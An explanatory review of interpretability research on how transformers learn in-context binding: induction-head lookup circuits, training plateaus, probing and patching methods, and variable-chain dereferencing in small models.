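# How in-context binding mechanisms emerge during transformer training

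## What in-context binding is and how researchers detect it

In-context binding is the ability of a language model to link items that are paired only in the current prompt, and to retrieve one of them when a question names the other. A model needs it to look up the value of a variable in a piece of code, or to keep track of which character in a story holds which object. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and researchers have known for some years that large trained transformers can bind. Few controlled studies have examined how this ability forms during training, and most of them are from 2025 and 2026.

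A language model can't use knowledge from earlier training to answer the prompt "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?" The answer is Ann, but if the two foods are swapped, it becomes Pete. By contrast, a model can complete "The Colosseum is in" because the association with Rome is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, conclude that a pairing like Ann and pie has to be stored in the activations, the temporary values that the network computes for each prompt. The activations must record more than which words occurred, since both versions of the prompt contain the same people and foods.

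Long before transformers, cognitive scientists debated whether a network without built-in variables can bind at all. The classicists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks struggle to explain how minds systematically recombine the parts of a thought. Paul Smolensky answered in 1990 with a scheme that represents a variable and its value together as a product of vectors. Gary Marcus later held that a network that did behave systematically would merely be implementing a classical machine with explicit variables. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) tested part of this by training a transformer without built-in variables and examining what mechanisms formed. A positive result counts against the claim that networks cannot bind, but it doesn't refute Marcus, since a learned lookup mechanism might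 be the implementation he had in mind.

### The parts of a transformer that binding uses

A transformer splits text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each into a vector. Each layer of the network reads from this vector and adds to it, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so it can store pieces of information in different subspaces (sets of directions). The vector at "pie" can therefore hold both the identity of the word and the fact that "Ann" came earlier in the clause.

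Each layer normally contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately, and several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, converts the match scores into weights that add up to one, and copies over a mixture of the values in those proportions. In symbols, the head adds to position i the vector

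hᵢ = Wₒ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Wᵥ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, Wᵥ extracts the value and Wₒ writes the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source, in A, is separate from the choice of what to copy, in the two W matrices. Lookup depends on this separation, because a head can find a position by one property, such as a stored copy of "Ann", and bring back another, such as "pie".

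Layers run in sequence, so a head in a later layer can match against what an earlier head wrote. Induction heads rely on this. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

Because these models predict the next token, a causal mask sets the attention weight on all later positions to zero, so information flows only from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", the position of "pie" can receive a copy of "Ann", but not the reverse. To answer "What does Ann love?", an attention head can look for the position that carries a copy of "Ann" and read off the food there. For "Who loves pie?", no person's position carries a copy of "pie". Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) argue in *Mixing Mechanisms* that the model must then fetch a pointer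 to the name and follow it in a second step, a route they call reflexive. The two questions may therefore need different circuits, even though a person would treat them as equivalent.

### Synthetic tasks and small models

Ordinary text mixes binding with other cues, so most experiments generate prompts by rule and draw the pairings at random. In the simplest family, key-value lookup, the prompt lists keys with their values and then repeats one key, and the model must produce that key's value. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) builds on this with sequences such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?, where the model must find b's value, 17, before it can add. The sequences have random padding scattered through the list so that no value has a predictable position.

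Entity-attribute tasks have the same logical form but look more like ordinary text, so they suit pretrained language models as well as small ones. A context pairs n entities with n attributes, and a query about the k-th entity should return the k-th attribute. Feng and Steinhardt, for instance, have Alice live in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then ask for Bob's city. To answer, the model must also recall from its weights that Thailand's capital is Bangkok. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a harder version, in which the prompt lists eight entities with an obligation each, continues with 64 random tokens as interference, and asks for one entity's obligation. Each trial uses newly drawn pairs, so an entity's name carries no information about its obligation.

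Resolving a chain of variable assignments takes more than a single match, because the queried variable is often assigned another variable rather than a digit. In the programs of Wu and colleagues, 16 lines each assign a variable either a digit or another variable, as in k=2, j=k, w=j, and a final line queries one variable. To answer for w, the model must go from w to j, from j to k, and from k to 2. Following the assignments like this is called dereferencing, and each step is a hop. The queried chain is one to four hops long, and the remaining assignments form distractor chains, some of which branch off the queried one.

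Studies of how binding emerges mostly train small models on such tasks from random starting weights. The experimenter then knows all of the training data, and can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any point in training and examine it with the same tools as the finished model. Wu and colleagues did this with a 12-layer model of 37.8 million parameters, trained on 450,000 programs. Experimenters can also change one property of the data and train again, which is hard to do with a large language model. Exoo and colleagues used a smaller model, with two layers, one attention head in each, no biases, no normalization and no MLP in the first layer. It was small enough that they could interpret individual weight matrices.

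A circuit found in a simplified model may owe its form to the simplification. Elhage and colleagues, who studied attention-only models of at most two layers when GPT-3 already had 96, called the omission of MLPs a major weakness of their work. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on a pattern-completion task close to one that other researchers had used on large pretrained models. The first stage of the learned mechanism resembled the one in the large models, but in the second stage the small network rotated vectors within the residual stream, while the large models used two further types of attention head.

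Exoo and colleagues focus their circuit analysis on a single training run, though they expect it to hold for others. Wu and colleagues trained with six random seeds and saw similar accuracy curves each time, but their detailed account of the circuit comes from the original run.

### What accuracy and probes can establish

Researchers first check whether a model answers correctly on combinations left out of training. Wu and colleagues trained a new model without 10% of the variable-number combinations and tested it on them. Its accuracy closely followed that of the model trained on the full data. Exoo and colleagues kept certain variables out of the first or last position in the sum during training, and the model still reached 99.6% accuracy on sums that put those variables in the excluded positions. Such results make it unlikely that a model has merely memorized specific cases.

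They provide much less evidence about how the model gets its answers. On the prompt about Ann and Pete, a model that returns the person in the first pair and a model that searches for "pie" both answer Ann, and both would stay correct with any new names and foods. Researchers have to examine a model's internals to tell which method it uses.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that an experimenter trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, for example which food belongs to the person in the question. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the vector contains that property in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and colleagues found that the vector often contained the right pairing even when the model gave a different answer. They ran the eight-pair task on 16 public checkpoints of language models, 14 of which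 made enough errors to analyse. On the prompts that a model got wrong, the probe still identified the correct obligation, on average, 19.6 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected from picking at random among the eight in the list. When the list stayed the same and only the queried entity changed, the probe's output tended to change too, so it was not just detecting which words were present or recent.

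In the same study, pushing the vector towards the pairing that the probe had decoded raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. A random push of equal size corrected fewer errors, so the later layers can evidently respond to the decoded direction. But the study applied these pushes to prompts that the models had failed, so we can't infer from this what the models rely on when they succeed unaided.

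A probe can also mislead by learning too much on its own. *Probing Classifiers*, a survey by Belinkov (2021), discusses control tasks as a safeguard. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, researchers train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels, which it can fit only by memorizing, and measure how much higher its accuracy is on the real labels. When a probe fails, the result shows only that a linear readout does not work at the chosen point in the network, according to *Excess Separability* (2026).

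Wu and colleagues used probes to try to read the current value of all 26 variables from the vector at the end of each program line. The best layer gave 30.87% accuracy on the variables that had a value, and 8.90% on complete program states. When they exchanged small subspaces of the residual stream between programs, however, the answer changed as predicted in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for variable names. These results are compatible because the probes tested for a full table of variables at the line breaks, while the exchanges concerned the content of one assignment at the token to the right of the equals sign. Linear classifiers had also helped to select the exchanged subspaces, so the results don't show that probes fail where interventions succeed. The low scores are evidence only against a complete, linearly readable table in a single vector.

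### Interventions, and what they test for

An interchange intervention replaces an activation with the value it takes when the model processes a different prompt, chosen by the researcher. Many papers call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two names as synonyms. If the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts, the activation has some control over the answer, which no probe can show. In work on binding, the hypotheses usually concern how the model finds the right pair.

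In positional retrieval, the model finds the answer by its pair's position in the list. It uses the word "pie" in the question to identify the first pair as the relevant one, then returns whichever person is in the first pair.

In content-based retrieval, the model finds the answer by matching the identity of the queried item. It locates the pair that contains "pie", wherever that pair appears in the context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this lexical retrieval, and other papers call it symbolic.

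A binding ID is an abstract tag that the model attaches to both members of a pair, regardless of which words they are. "Ann" and "pie" would share one tag, "Pete" and "jam" another, and the model would answer by finding the person whose tag matches the tag on "pie". Feng and Steinhardt report such tags in large pretrained models. They number the tags by the order of the pairs, so the idea resembles positional retrieval, but on their account the link should survive if an experimenter moves the tagged vectors to other positions.

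The two-pair example can illustrate an intervention. The experimenter first runs the model on the source prompt, "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", and saves the residual stream at the last token, at a layer where the model has identified the relevant pair but not yet retrieved the name. She then runs the model on "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam. Who loves pie?", replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers finish. The correct answer to both prompts is Ann, but her pair comes second in the source prompt and first in the new one. If the saved vector encodes "second pair", the remaining layers will retrieve the person from the second pair of the new prompt, and the model will answer Pete. If it encodes "the pair with pie", the model will answer Ann.

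If the model outputs Pete, that would be strong evidence for position, because Pete is the right answer to neither prompt and so the saved vector could not have contained it as a finished answer. Ann would be much weaker evidence for content, because the model could output Ann as a result of a pointer to Ann, a finished answer in the saved vector, or a patch at a place that has no influence.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoid most of this by using four pairs. Their original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. After the patch, an answer of "jam" indicates that the model used position, "ale" content and "pie" a direct pointer, while "tea" means the patch had no effect. But "pie" might also be the source prompt's finished answer, carried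 over by the patch, so they added prompts in which that answer is a food missing from the original list. The model would still output a finished answer in these prompts, but a pointer would have no matching word to retrieve.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of a patch also matters. Patching an activation from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If two components must both work, damaging either disrupts the behaviour, but restoring only one may have no effect. If one can substitute for the other, damaging one may do little because a backup head partly compensates. Any result also applies only to the difference between the chosen prompts. Both prompts about Ann and Pete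 contain "loves", so that experiment would miss a component that handles the verb.

Despite these complications, interventions can reveal a difference that accuracy on familiar data does not show. In Li and Webb's pattern task, the model sees one example of the form ABA or ABB, made of arbitrary tokens, and must complete a second example with the same pattern. To test whether the model represents the roles A and B abstractly, they subtracted the average vector for one role from the residual stream at the example's last token and added the average vector for the other. They then measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the answer changed to the one implied by the other role. They also varied how many tokens appeared in only one role during training. The flip rate was 98% when no tokens were restricted in this way. It fell to nearly zero when every token had a fixed role, so that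 a model could succeed by learning which tokens were "A" tokens, though accuracy on new prompts of the training kind stayed near its maximum. A low flip rate does not prove that a model has no abstract roles, since this test would miss any stored at other positions or in a form that average vectors do not capture.

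## The two-step lookup circuit and how training builds it

The smallest prompt that needs a lookup is k₁ v₁ k₂ v₂ k₁, which has two key-value pairs followed by one of the keys again. The correct continuation is v₁. Small transformers usually learn to produce it with a lookup circuit made of two attention heads in successive layers. The first head stores a copy of each key at the position of its value, and the second matches the queried key against these copies and retrieves the value. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls the first a previous-token head and the second an induction head.

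### How the two heads find a value

The word "key" has two meanings here. A key such as k₁ is the first token of a pair in the prompt. A key vector is a vector that an attention head computes at every position, regardless of the token.

The previous-token head attends by position alone. Whatever the tokens are, the query vector at position 4 matches the key vector at position 3, the query at position 3 matches the key at position 2, and so on. Each position therefore receives a copy of the token just before it. The head writes this copy into a separate subspace, which keeps "this token is v₁" distinct from "the token before this one was k₁" for later layers.

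| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | k₁ | v₁ | k₂ | v₂ | k₁ |
| Copy of the previous token | none | k₁ | v₁ | k₂ | v₂ |

In the second layer, the induction head builds its query vector from the token at position 5, k₁, and its key vectors from the copies in the bottom row. Among the copies, k₁ appears only at position 2, so the head attends there. It reads that position's own token, v₁, and its output weights raise the probability of v₁ as the next token. If the head compared k₁ with the tokens in the middle row instead, the best match would be position 1, and it would retrieve k₁ itself.

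The share of attention that position i gives to position j is

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

where the match score sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the query vector at i with the key vector at j, and the sum runs over every position that i can attend to. The exponential turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in attention. Suppose that position 2 scores 4 and the three other positions before the query score 0, and leave out the query's own position for simplicity. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, position 2 gets 54.6 / 57.6, or about 95% of the attention.

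A longer list requires a higher score. With 31 competing positions instead of three, a score of 4 gets only 64% of the attention, and the head needs a score of about 6.4 to get back to 95%. Repeated keys cause a different problem. If k₁ occurs twice with different values, both values carry a copy of k₁ and both score 4, so the head returns an even mixture of the two unless something else, such as position, favors one.

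Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to read. They show the model a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and check whether the head raises the probability of the token that came next the first time. Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on stored knowledge about which words go together. The rule works for nearly any pair of tokens, so a model can use it on pairs that never appeared in training.

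### Why one layer is not enough

A head in the first layer can read only the tokens and their positions. At position 2, the residual stream contains v₁ and the position number but nothing yet about k₁, so nothing makes the query k₁ match v₁ better than v₂. Extra heads in the same layer don't help, because they all read the same input at the same time. One of them could find the earlier k₁ at position 1, but there is no later head that could use that result to attend to position 2.

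*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) turns this into a proof using a communication puzzle. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob has the position of one bit in it. Alice may send Bob a single message, after which he must name the bit at his position. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must be at least as long as the list. The proof represents the puzzle as a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with tokens chosen by Bob. Bob places a marker token just before the bit he needs and repeats it at the end of the sequence, so a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would output that bit.

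But the output of a first-layer head is a ratio of two sums over positions, and each term depends only on the query and a single earlier token. Alice can therefore sum the terms for her own tokens and send Bob the totals, and Bob can add his terms and finish the calculation. If the transformer were small, her message would be shorter than the list, which is impossible. So the product of the number of heads, the dimension of their vectors, and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. This argument doesn't apply to two layers, because the second layer's terms already mix Alice's tokens with Bob's. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the length.

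The theorem concerns how the required size grows, so it doesn't exclude a wide one-layer model that handles short prompts. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) compared one-layer and two-layer transformers experimentally, using sequences of characters that mostly follow the letter statistics of Shakespeare's text. In each sequence, however, a few trigger characters are always followed by their own partner characters, which are drawn anew for that sequence. A model can store the general statistics in its weights, but it can find a trigger's partner only in the context. From a trigger's second occurrence on, a two-layer transformer predicted the partner with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in all sequences, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

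### The order in which training builds the parts

Bietti and colleagues also gave an early account of how the circuit forms. They simplified the two-layer model by training only three matrices and leaving the embeddings and the other attention matrices at their random starting values. One trained matrix sets where the first head attends, another sets where the second head attends, and the third turns the token that the second head retrieves into a prediction.

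They treat each trained matrix as an associative memory, a sum of the form

W = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ uᵢᵀ

in which every term stores a link from an input vector uᵢ to an output vector vⱼ with strength αᵢⱼ. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so multiplying W by one stored input returns roughly its partner and little else. For the first head, the links join each position to the one before it. For the second, they join each trigger character to the first head's copy of that character. This view allowed the experimenters to test, at any moment in training, what fraction of the required links each matrix had learned.

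To find the order of learning, researchers froze different matrices for the first 300 training steps. The two attention matrices learned nothing while the output matrix was frozen. The output matrix still learned its links while both attention matrices were frozen, although the model's accuracy stayed poor. When only one attention matrix was frozen at a time, the second layer's was easier to learn than the first layer's, and training them together seemed to help both. Learning therefore runs backwards through the circuit, from the output to the second-layer match and then to the first-layer copy.

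The output matrix can learn first because an untrained head attends almost uniformly, so it returns an average of everything in the context. When a trigger reappears, its partner must already be in that average, while any other given character may be missing. This weak regularity is enough for the output matrix to learn to turn a retrieved character into the prediction. Attending slightly more to the right position then lowers the loss, which gives the attention matrices a training signal. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, one gradient step on each matrix in this order produces the circuit. The proof shows that each step has a training signal once the previous step is complete, but not that ordinary training divides into such clean stages.

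In the same experiments, the model learned the general letter statistics before the lookup circuit. It learned the circuit more slowly when there were fewer triggers or only rare ones, which the researchers attribute to the output matrix being trained on fewer examples. Triggers that varied between sequences also slowed learning, apparently because the attention matrices had more links to store. But the induction head trained on varying triggers responded to any repeated character, while the one trained on fixed triggers responded only to those characters.

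In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the order and its timing for an even smaller model. The prompt contains N items, each followed by a label, and then repeats one item. The model has two attention layers with one head each, and it keeps the outputs of different layers side by side instead of adding them. Muşat and colleagues proved that, if all weights start at zero, training can change them in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. In their experiments, just three of the 19 grew large. Of these, γ sets how strongly the model outputs the label that the second head retrieves, β sets how strongly the queried item matches the first head's copies, and α sets how strongly each label attends to the item before it.

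They proved that γ always forms first, then β, then α. A part counts as formed when its strength passes one half. The time this takes grows in proportion to N for γ and to N² for β and α. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the whole circuit take about four times as long to form, and their simulations showed the same quadratic growth.

The match can form before the first head learns to copy, because that head already produces faint copies. Before training, it spreads its attention evenly over all the positions the causal mask allows, which are the current token and those before it. In k₁ v₁ k₂ v₂, the average at v₁ covers two tokens, so half of it is k₁. The average at v₂ covers four tokens, so a quarter of it is k₁ and a quarter is k₂. Each item therefore has its largest share in the label directly after it, and this is enough to start the match. As the list grows, the signal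 shrinks both because the copy is more diluted and because the second head's attention is spread over more positions, and these two effects together produce the N².

The proof of the timing needs strong assumptions: only the three parameters can change, the data are unlimited, all item, label and position vectors are exactly orthogonal, and the query always refers to the last pair. But when Muşat and colleagues let all 19 parameters vary, the three still grew in much the same way, only slightly more slowly. An ordinary two-layer transformer without MLPs, trained on a similar task, also developed the same structure in its weights. There is no such proof of when each part appears in larger models.

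### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Training curves for lookup tasks typically show a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement. A toy calculation can explain this shape. It is an illustration, and its numbers don't describe any real network. Let a be the strength of the first-layer copy and b the strength of the second-layer match, and suppose that the answer depends only on their product, with loss

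L = (1 − ab)² / 2

Gradient descent in continuous time changes the two strengths at the rates

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

so each part learns at a speed proportional to the strength of the other. If b is zero, changing a has no effect on the loss, and a doesn't move. If both are small, both move slowly.

When a and b start out equal they stay equal, and the product p = ab follows dp/dt = 2p(1 − p), the equation of an S-shaped logistic curve. Its solution gives the time until the product reaches one half, starting from strength a:

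t = ½ ln((1 − a²) / a²)

This comes to about 2.3 units of time for a starting strength of 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01. In the second case, the product rises only from 0.0001 to 0.01 during the first half of the wait, and the loss falls by only 2%. A weaker start lengthens the plateau but doesn't make the jump less steep, because the rise from 10% to 90% of the final strength takes about 2.2 units of time however small the starting strength is.

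If the second part is already built, with b fixed at 1, the loss becomes (1 − a)² / 2 and a grows fastest at the start. Even from zero, a gets halfway to 1 after 0.7 time units, with no plateau. If this explanation holds for real transformers, supplying a finished part during training should shorten or remove the plateau.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a method they call clamping. Clamping holds chosen activations at their ideal values from the first training step, so the rest of the network learns as if the part that computes them were already trained. They used two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each prompt contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by one of five labels assigned at random, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two, whose label the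 model had to predict. The model soon reached 50% accuracy by splitting its guess between the two labels in the prompt, stayed there for a long time, and then rose abruptly to 99.99%.

Giving the network a perfect previous-token attention pattern changed little, and the plateau and jump remained. When the researchers supplied the first layer's whole output, the jump took about 75,000 training iterations instead of 200,000. They then supplied everything the match requires, so the network only had to learn to copy the retrieved label to the output. The loss fell smoothly from the start, as in the toy model with b fixed at 1. When they instead supplied the copying step and left the network to learn the match, a short plateau and a jump of about 50,000 iterations returned. Supplying the first layer as well removed most of the plateau and jump.

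Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts of the circuit delay each other's learning: the first-layer copy, the second-layer match and the second-layer copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the last of these was easy to learn. The result is compatible with Bietti and colleagues' finding that the output matrix is learned first, because the part learned first can still delay the others.

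The matching toy loss has three factors. Singh and colleagues analyse a loss of this kind, extending a two-factor model that Jermyn and Shlegeris published in 2022. With a third factor, the product of the strengths takes much longer to grow. If all three strengths start at 0.1, their product reaches one half at a time of about 9, compared with 2.3 for two factors. If they start at 0.01, it takes until about 99, compared with 4.6.

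Clamping also showed why different changes to the data delay the circuit. Adding image classes slowed only the learning of the matching step, while adding labels slowed only the learning of the copying step. Both changes look like the same delay on the full training curve, so we can't tell from the curve alone which step is late.

The trained networks contained more than one copy of the circuit. They had three previous-token heads, and many of the eight second-layer heads acted as induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, yet that head could reach 98% accuracy with all other second-layer heads switched off. Each second-layer head could also learn the task without the others, but later in training, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning even though they add little to the final accuracy.

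Cooperation between layers may not be the only source of abruptness. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) isolated the first-layer copy by training a single attention layer to output the previous token at each position. With standard attention, the loss dropped suddenly once the training set reached about 300 sequences. With linear attention, which leaves out the exponential, copying emerged gradually. This drop occurs as the training set grows, while the toy calculation concerns training time, so the two results aren't directly competing explanations. But even a single head has to learn both where to attend and what to write, and the exponential seems to make its transition sharper.

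### How list length and repetition change the timing

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the length of the plateau in a key-value task with small transformers that included MLPs and normalization. They took the end of the plateau to be the moment when accuracy reached 5%, and fitted it with the formula

T = 0.55 × V^0.79 × N^2.25

where V is the number of different tokens and N the number of pairs in the prompt. Doubling the vocabulary made the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs made it about 4.8 times as long. The second figure is near the factor of four that Muşat and colleagues derived for a much simpler model. The agreement is encouraging, though the two studies define the end of the wait differently, and Zucchet and colleagues found in a related task that the exponents shift with the optimizer and the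 architecture.

Zucchet and colleagues saw only one jump, with both attention layers learning their patterns at the same time. This may be compatible with the strict order in Muşat and colleagues' proof. In that proof, the first-layer copy grows very quickly once the other two parts are in place, so the two attention patterns could well appear together on an ordinary training curve.

They then tested two kinds of repetition. In the first, the queried key occurs several times within a prompt. In the second, two keys are queried more often than the others across the training set. On test prompts without repetition, the ability appeared up to four times sooner with the first kind and up to twice as soon with the second.

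Their theory for a simpler regression task suggests why. If the relevant token occurs B times in a prompt, uniform attention already gives it B times as much weight, which makes the initial signal B times stronger. Frequency across prompts helps less directly. The model learns early how to turn a frequent token into an output, so attending to the right position becomes useful, and the better attention then speeds up learning for all the other tokens.

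Too much repetition led to a different solution. When the queried key occurs two or more times, a model can succeed by picking the most frequent value in the prompt, without matching keys. Such a model has low training loss but fails on prompts where every key occurs once. With heavy repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only very late. Zucchet and colleagues think this happens because the few training prompts without repetition eventually lead the model to learn a real lookup. A falling training loss alone therefore doesn't show which of the two solutions is forming.

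### The first step in other tasks

The previous-token copy also appears in tasks without key-value lookup. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict the next state of simulated dynamical systems, where each token is a vector of numbers. The systems were linear and fully visible to the model, linear but only partly visible, or nonlinear. In all three cases, the early layers learned to combine neighbouring tokens in one vector, which the researchers call token binding. For the fully visible linear systems, a linear probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first attention layer's output. In a seven-layer model trained on these systems, that layer's attention was, on average, concentrated on the current and previous positions. In the partly visible systems, one observation didn't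 determine the next, and the first layer stored several earlier tokens.

Von Oswald and colleagues identify this first-layer copying step with the first half of the induction circuit. The behaviour of later layers fitted a gradual procedure that estimates the system's rule from all the stored pairs at once, rather than picking out the single best match as the second half of the induction circuit does. The first-layer copy may therefore be a general-purpose component that training combines with different second steps. They use "binding" to mean only that two neighbouring tokens share a vector, which does not guarantee that the model can retrieve one from the other. The evidence for the copy comes mostly from probes and attention patterns, although it agrees with the causal experiments on lookup tasks.

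The same study found a drawback to copying from every position. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained models a list of inputs and their matching outputs, the first layer correctly joined each output to its own input, but also joined each new input to the unrelated output before it. The models' early predictions got worse before they improved, and the researchers attribute this to the false pairs. In the table for k₁ v₁ k₂ v₂ k₁, position 3 likewise stores v₁ beside k₂, though the two belong to different pairs.

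### What the circuit cannot do

The false pair does no harm as long as every query is a key and the right answer is its value. But if the query is v₁ and the right answer is its key, k₁, the induction head attends to position 3, which holds a copy of v₁, and returns k₂. Position 2 has the information needed for the right answer, with v₁ as its token and k₁ as its copy. A differently wired head could match the query against the tokens themselves and return the copy. Muşat and colleagues' small model has parameters for these two operations, but they are not among the three that grow when the right answer to every query is a label.

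A previous-token head also depends on a fixed distance between the members of a pair. In "Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam", the word before each food is "loves", so both foods would receive the same useless copy. A head that copied from two positions back would handle this sentence but fail on "Ann really loves pie". Storing several preceding tokens may help, as von Oswald and colleagues' models did for partly visible systems. *What One Cannot, Two Can*, a theoretical paper from 2025, shows that two layers can also match a longer key made of the last several tokens, but this result covers only unbroken runs of tokens. When the gap varies freely, the first head has to attend based on content or grammar, for example to the subject of the clause.

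Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads in larger models can match tokens that are similar but not identical, such as the same word in two languages. This would relax the need for identical keys, but it would not handle a gap of variable length.

The circuit also performs only one match. It uses both heads for the first hop, so following a chain of assignments requires more layers or a different method.

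## How a small transformer learns to follow chains of assignments

The main study of how a transformer learns to follow chains of assignments is a peer-reviewed paper by Wu and colleagues, presented at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. All its results come from one architecture and one method of generating programs.

### An earlier chain task

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs and colleagues, 2022) had already used chains of variables to study reasoning in transformers. In the simplest version of its task, LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), each variable equals +1, −1, or plus or minus another variable. Each input is a chain of 12 clauses, such as a=+1; b=−a; c=+b, shuffled into random order, and the model must give the value of every variable. The researchers compared BERT, which has separate weights in each layer, with ALBERT, which uses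 the same weights in every layer. Neither model has a causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole input.

Both models, trained from random starting weights, learned the last variable in the chain before almost all the others, although it is the furthest from the known value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models took a shortcut. The last variable is the only one that appears once, and its value depends only on whether the total number of minus signs is even or odd, so a model can get it right by counting them. Later in training, accuracy on this variable dropped and then rose again with the rest, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had abandoned the shortcut.

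The shortcut also made the models worse at extending the chain. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on the first five variables plus the last did worse on the variables in between than models trained on the first five alone, even though they had more information. Without the last variable in training, ALBERT extended the chain better than BERT. After training on the first six variables, ALBERT reached near-perfect accuracy on two more, while BERT was only somewhat better than chance on one.

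A BERT model pretrained on ordinary text avoided the shortcut and handled longer chains much better. It already had attention heads that attend to other occurrences of the same token, and heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. Training a fresh model to produce these two attention patterns, using only random tokens, recovered much of the advantage. The patterns loosely resemble the two steps of a lookup, since one matches a name across clauses and the other moves information within a clause.

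### How the programs were generated

In Wu and colleagues' programs, every assignment line has four tokens: a variable, an equals sign, a digit or an earlier variable, and a newline. The query on the last line has the form `#z:`.

The generator writes the lines in order. Line 1 always assigns a digit, because no earlier variable exists. Each later line has a 30% chance of assigning a digit and a 70% chance of assigning an earlier variable. To choose that variable, the generator weights each existing chain by the cube of its length, so a chain of two assignments is eight times as likely to grow as a chain of one. The generator picks the queried variable with the same weights, then rejects surplus programs so that queries of one, two, three and four hops are equally common.

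Wu and colleagues chose this scheme because in early experiments with uniform choice, shorter chains or fewer distractors, models could answer without tracking any assignments, for instance by favouring the longest chain. Cubic weighting gives a program several long chains, so a model cannot identify the right one by length alone.

But the same weighting also means that the root of a long chain, the digit it starts from, is often on line 1 or 2. A chain that starts early has more lines in which to grow, and the longer it gets, the more likely it is to grow further. Since the generator is also more likely to query variables on long chains, the correct answer is often on one of these two lines.

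The model resembles GPT-2, with eight attention heads in each layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. It trained for 105,400 steps to predict the next token over complete programs with their answers. Most of the program text is random, but cubic weighting makes variables at the end of long chains more likely to appear on the right of a later line. A model that tracks chain length can predict such lines slightly better. That advantage may have provided a training signal for following chains even before the query, a possibility that Wu and colleagues do not examine.

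### How the value moves through the finished model

One program that Wu and colleagues traced contains the lines `b=8`, `q=b` and `z=q`, mixed in with distractor lines, and ends with the query `#z:`. They used interchange interventions, replacing the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time with its value from a run in which the 8 was replaced by another digit.

The positions with strong effects were the right-hand sides of the three assignments, followed by the z and the colon in the query. The value moves from the 8 to the b in q=b, then to the q in z=q, then to the z in the query, and finally to the colon, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers also patched individual heads, using only programs whose answer comes after line 2, and found the heads that carry the value.

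| Step | Position that receives the 8 | Heads with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| First hop | b in q=b | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | q in z=q, then z in #z: | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Output | the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 (head 3 in layer 8) contributes to both the second and the third hop. It can do so only if the vectors it reads have a similar form at both hops, so the model seems to reuse one operation at different depths of the chain.

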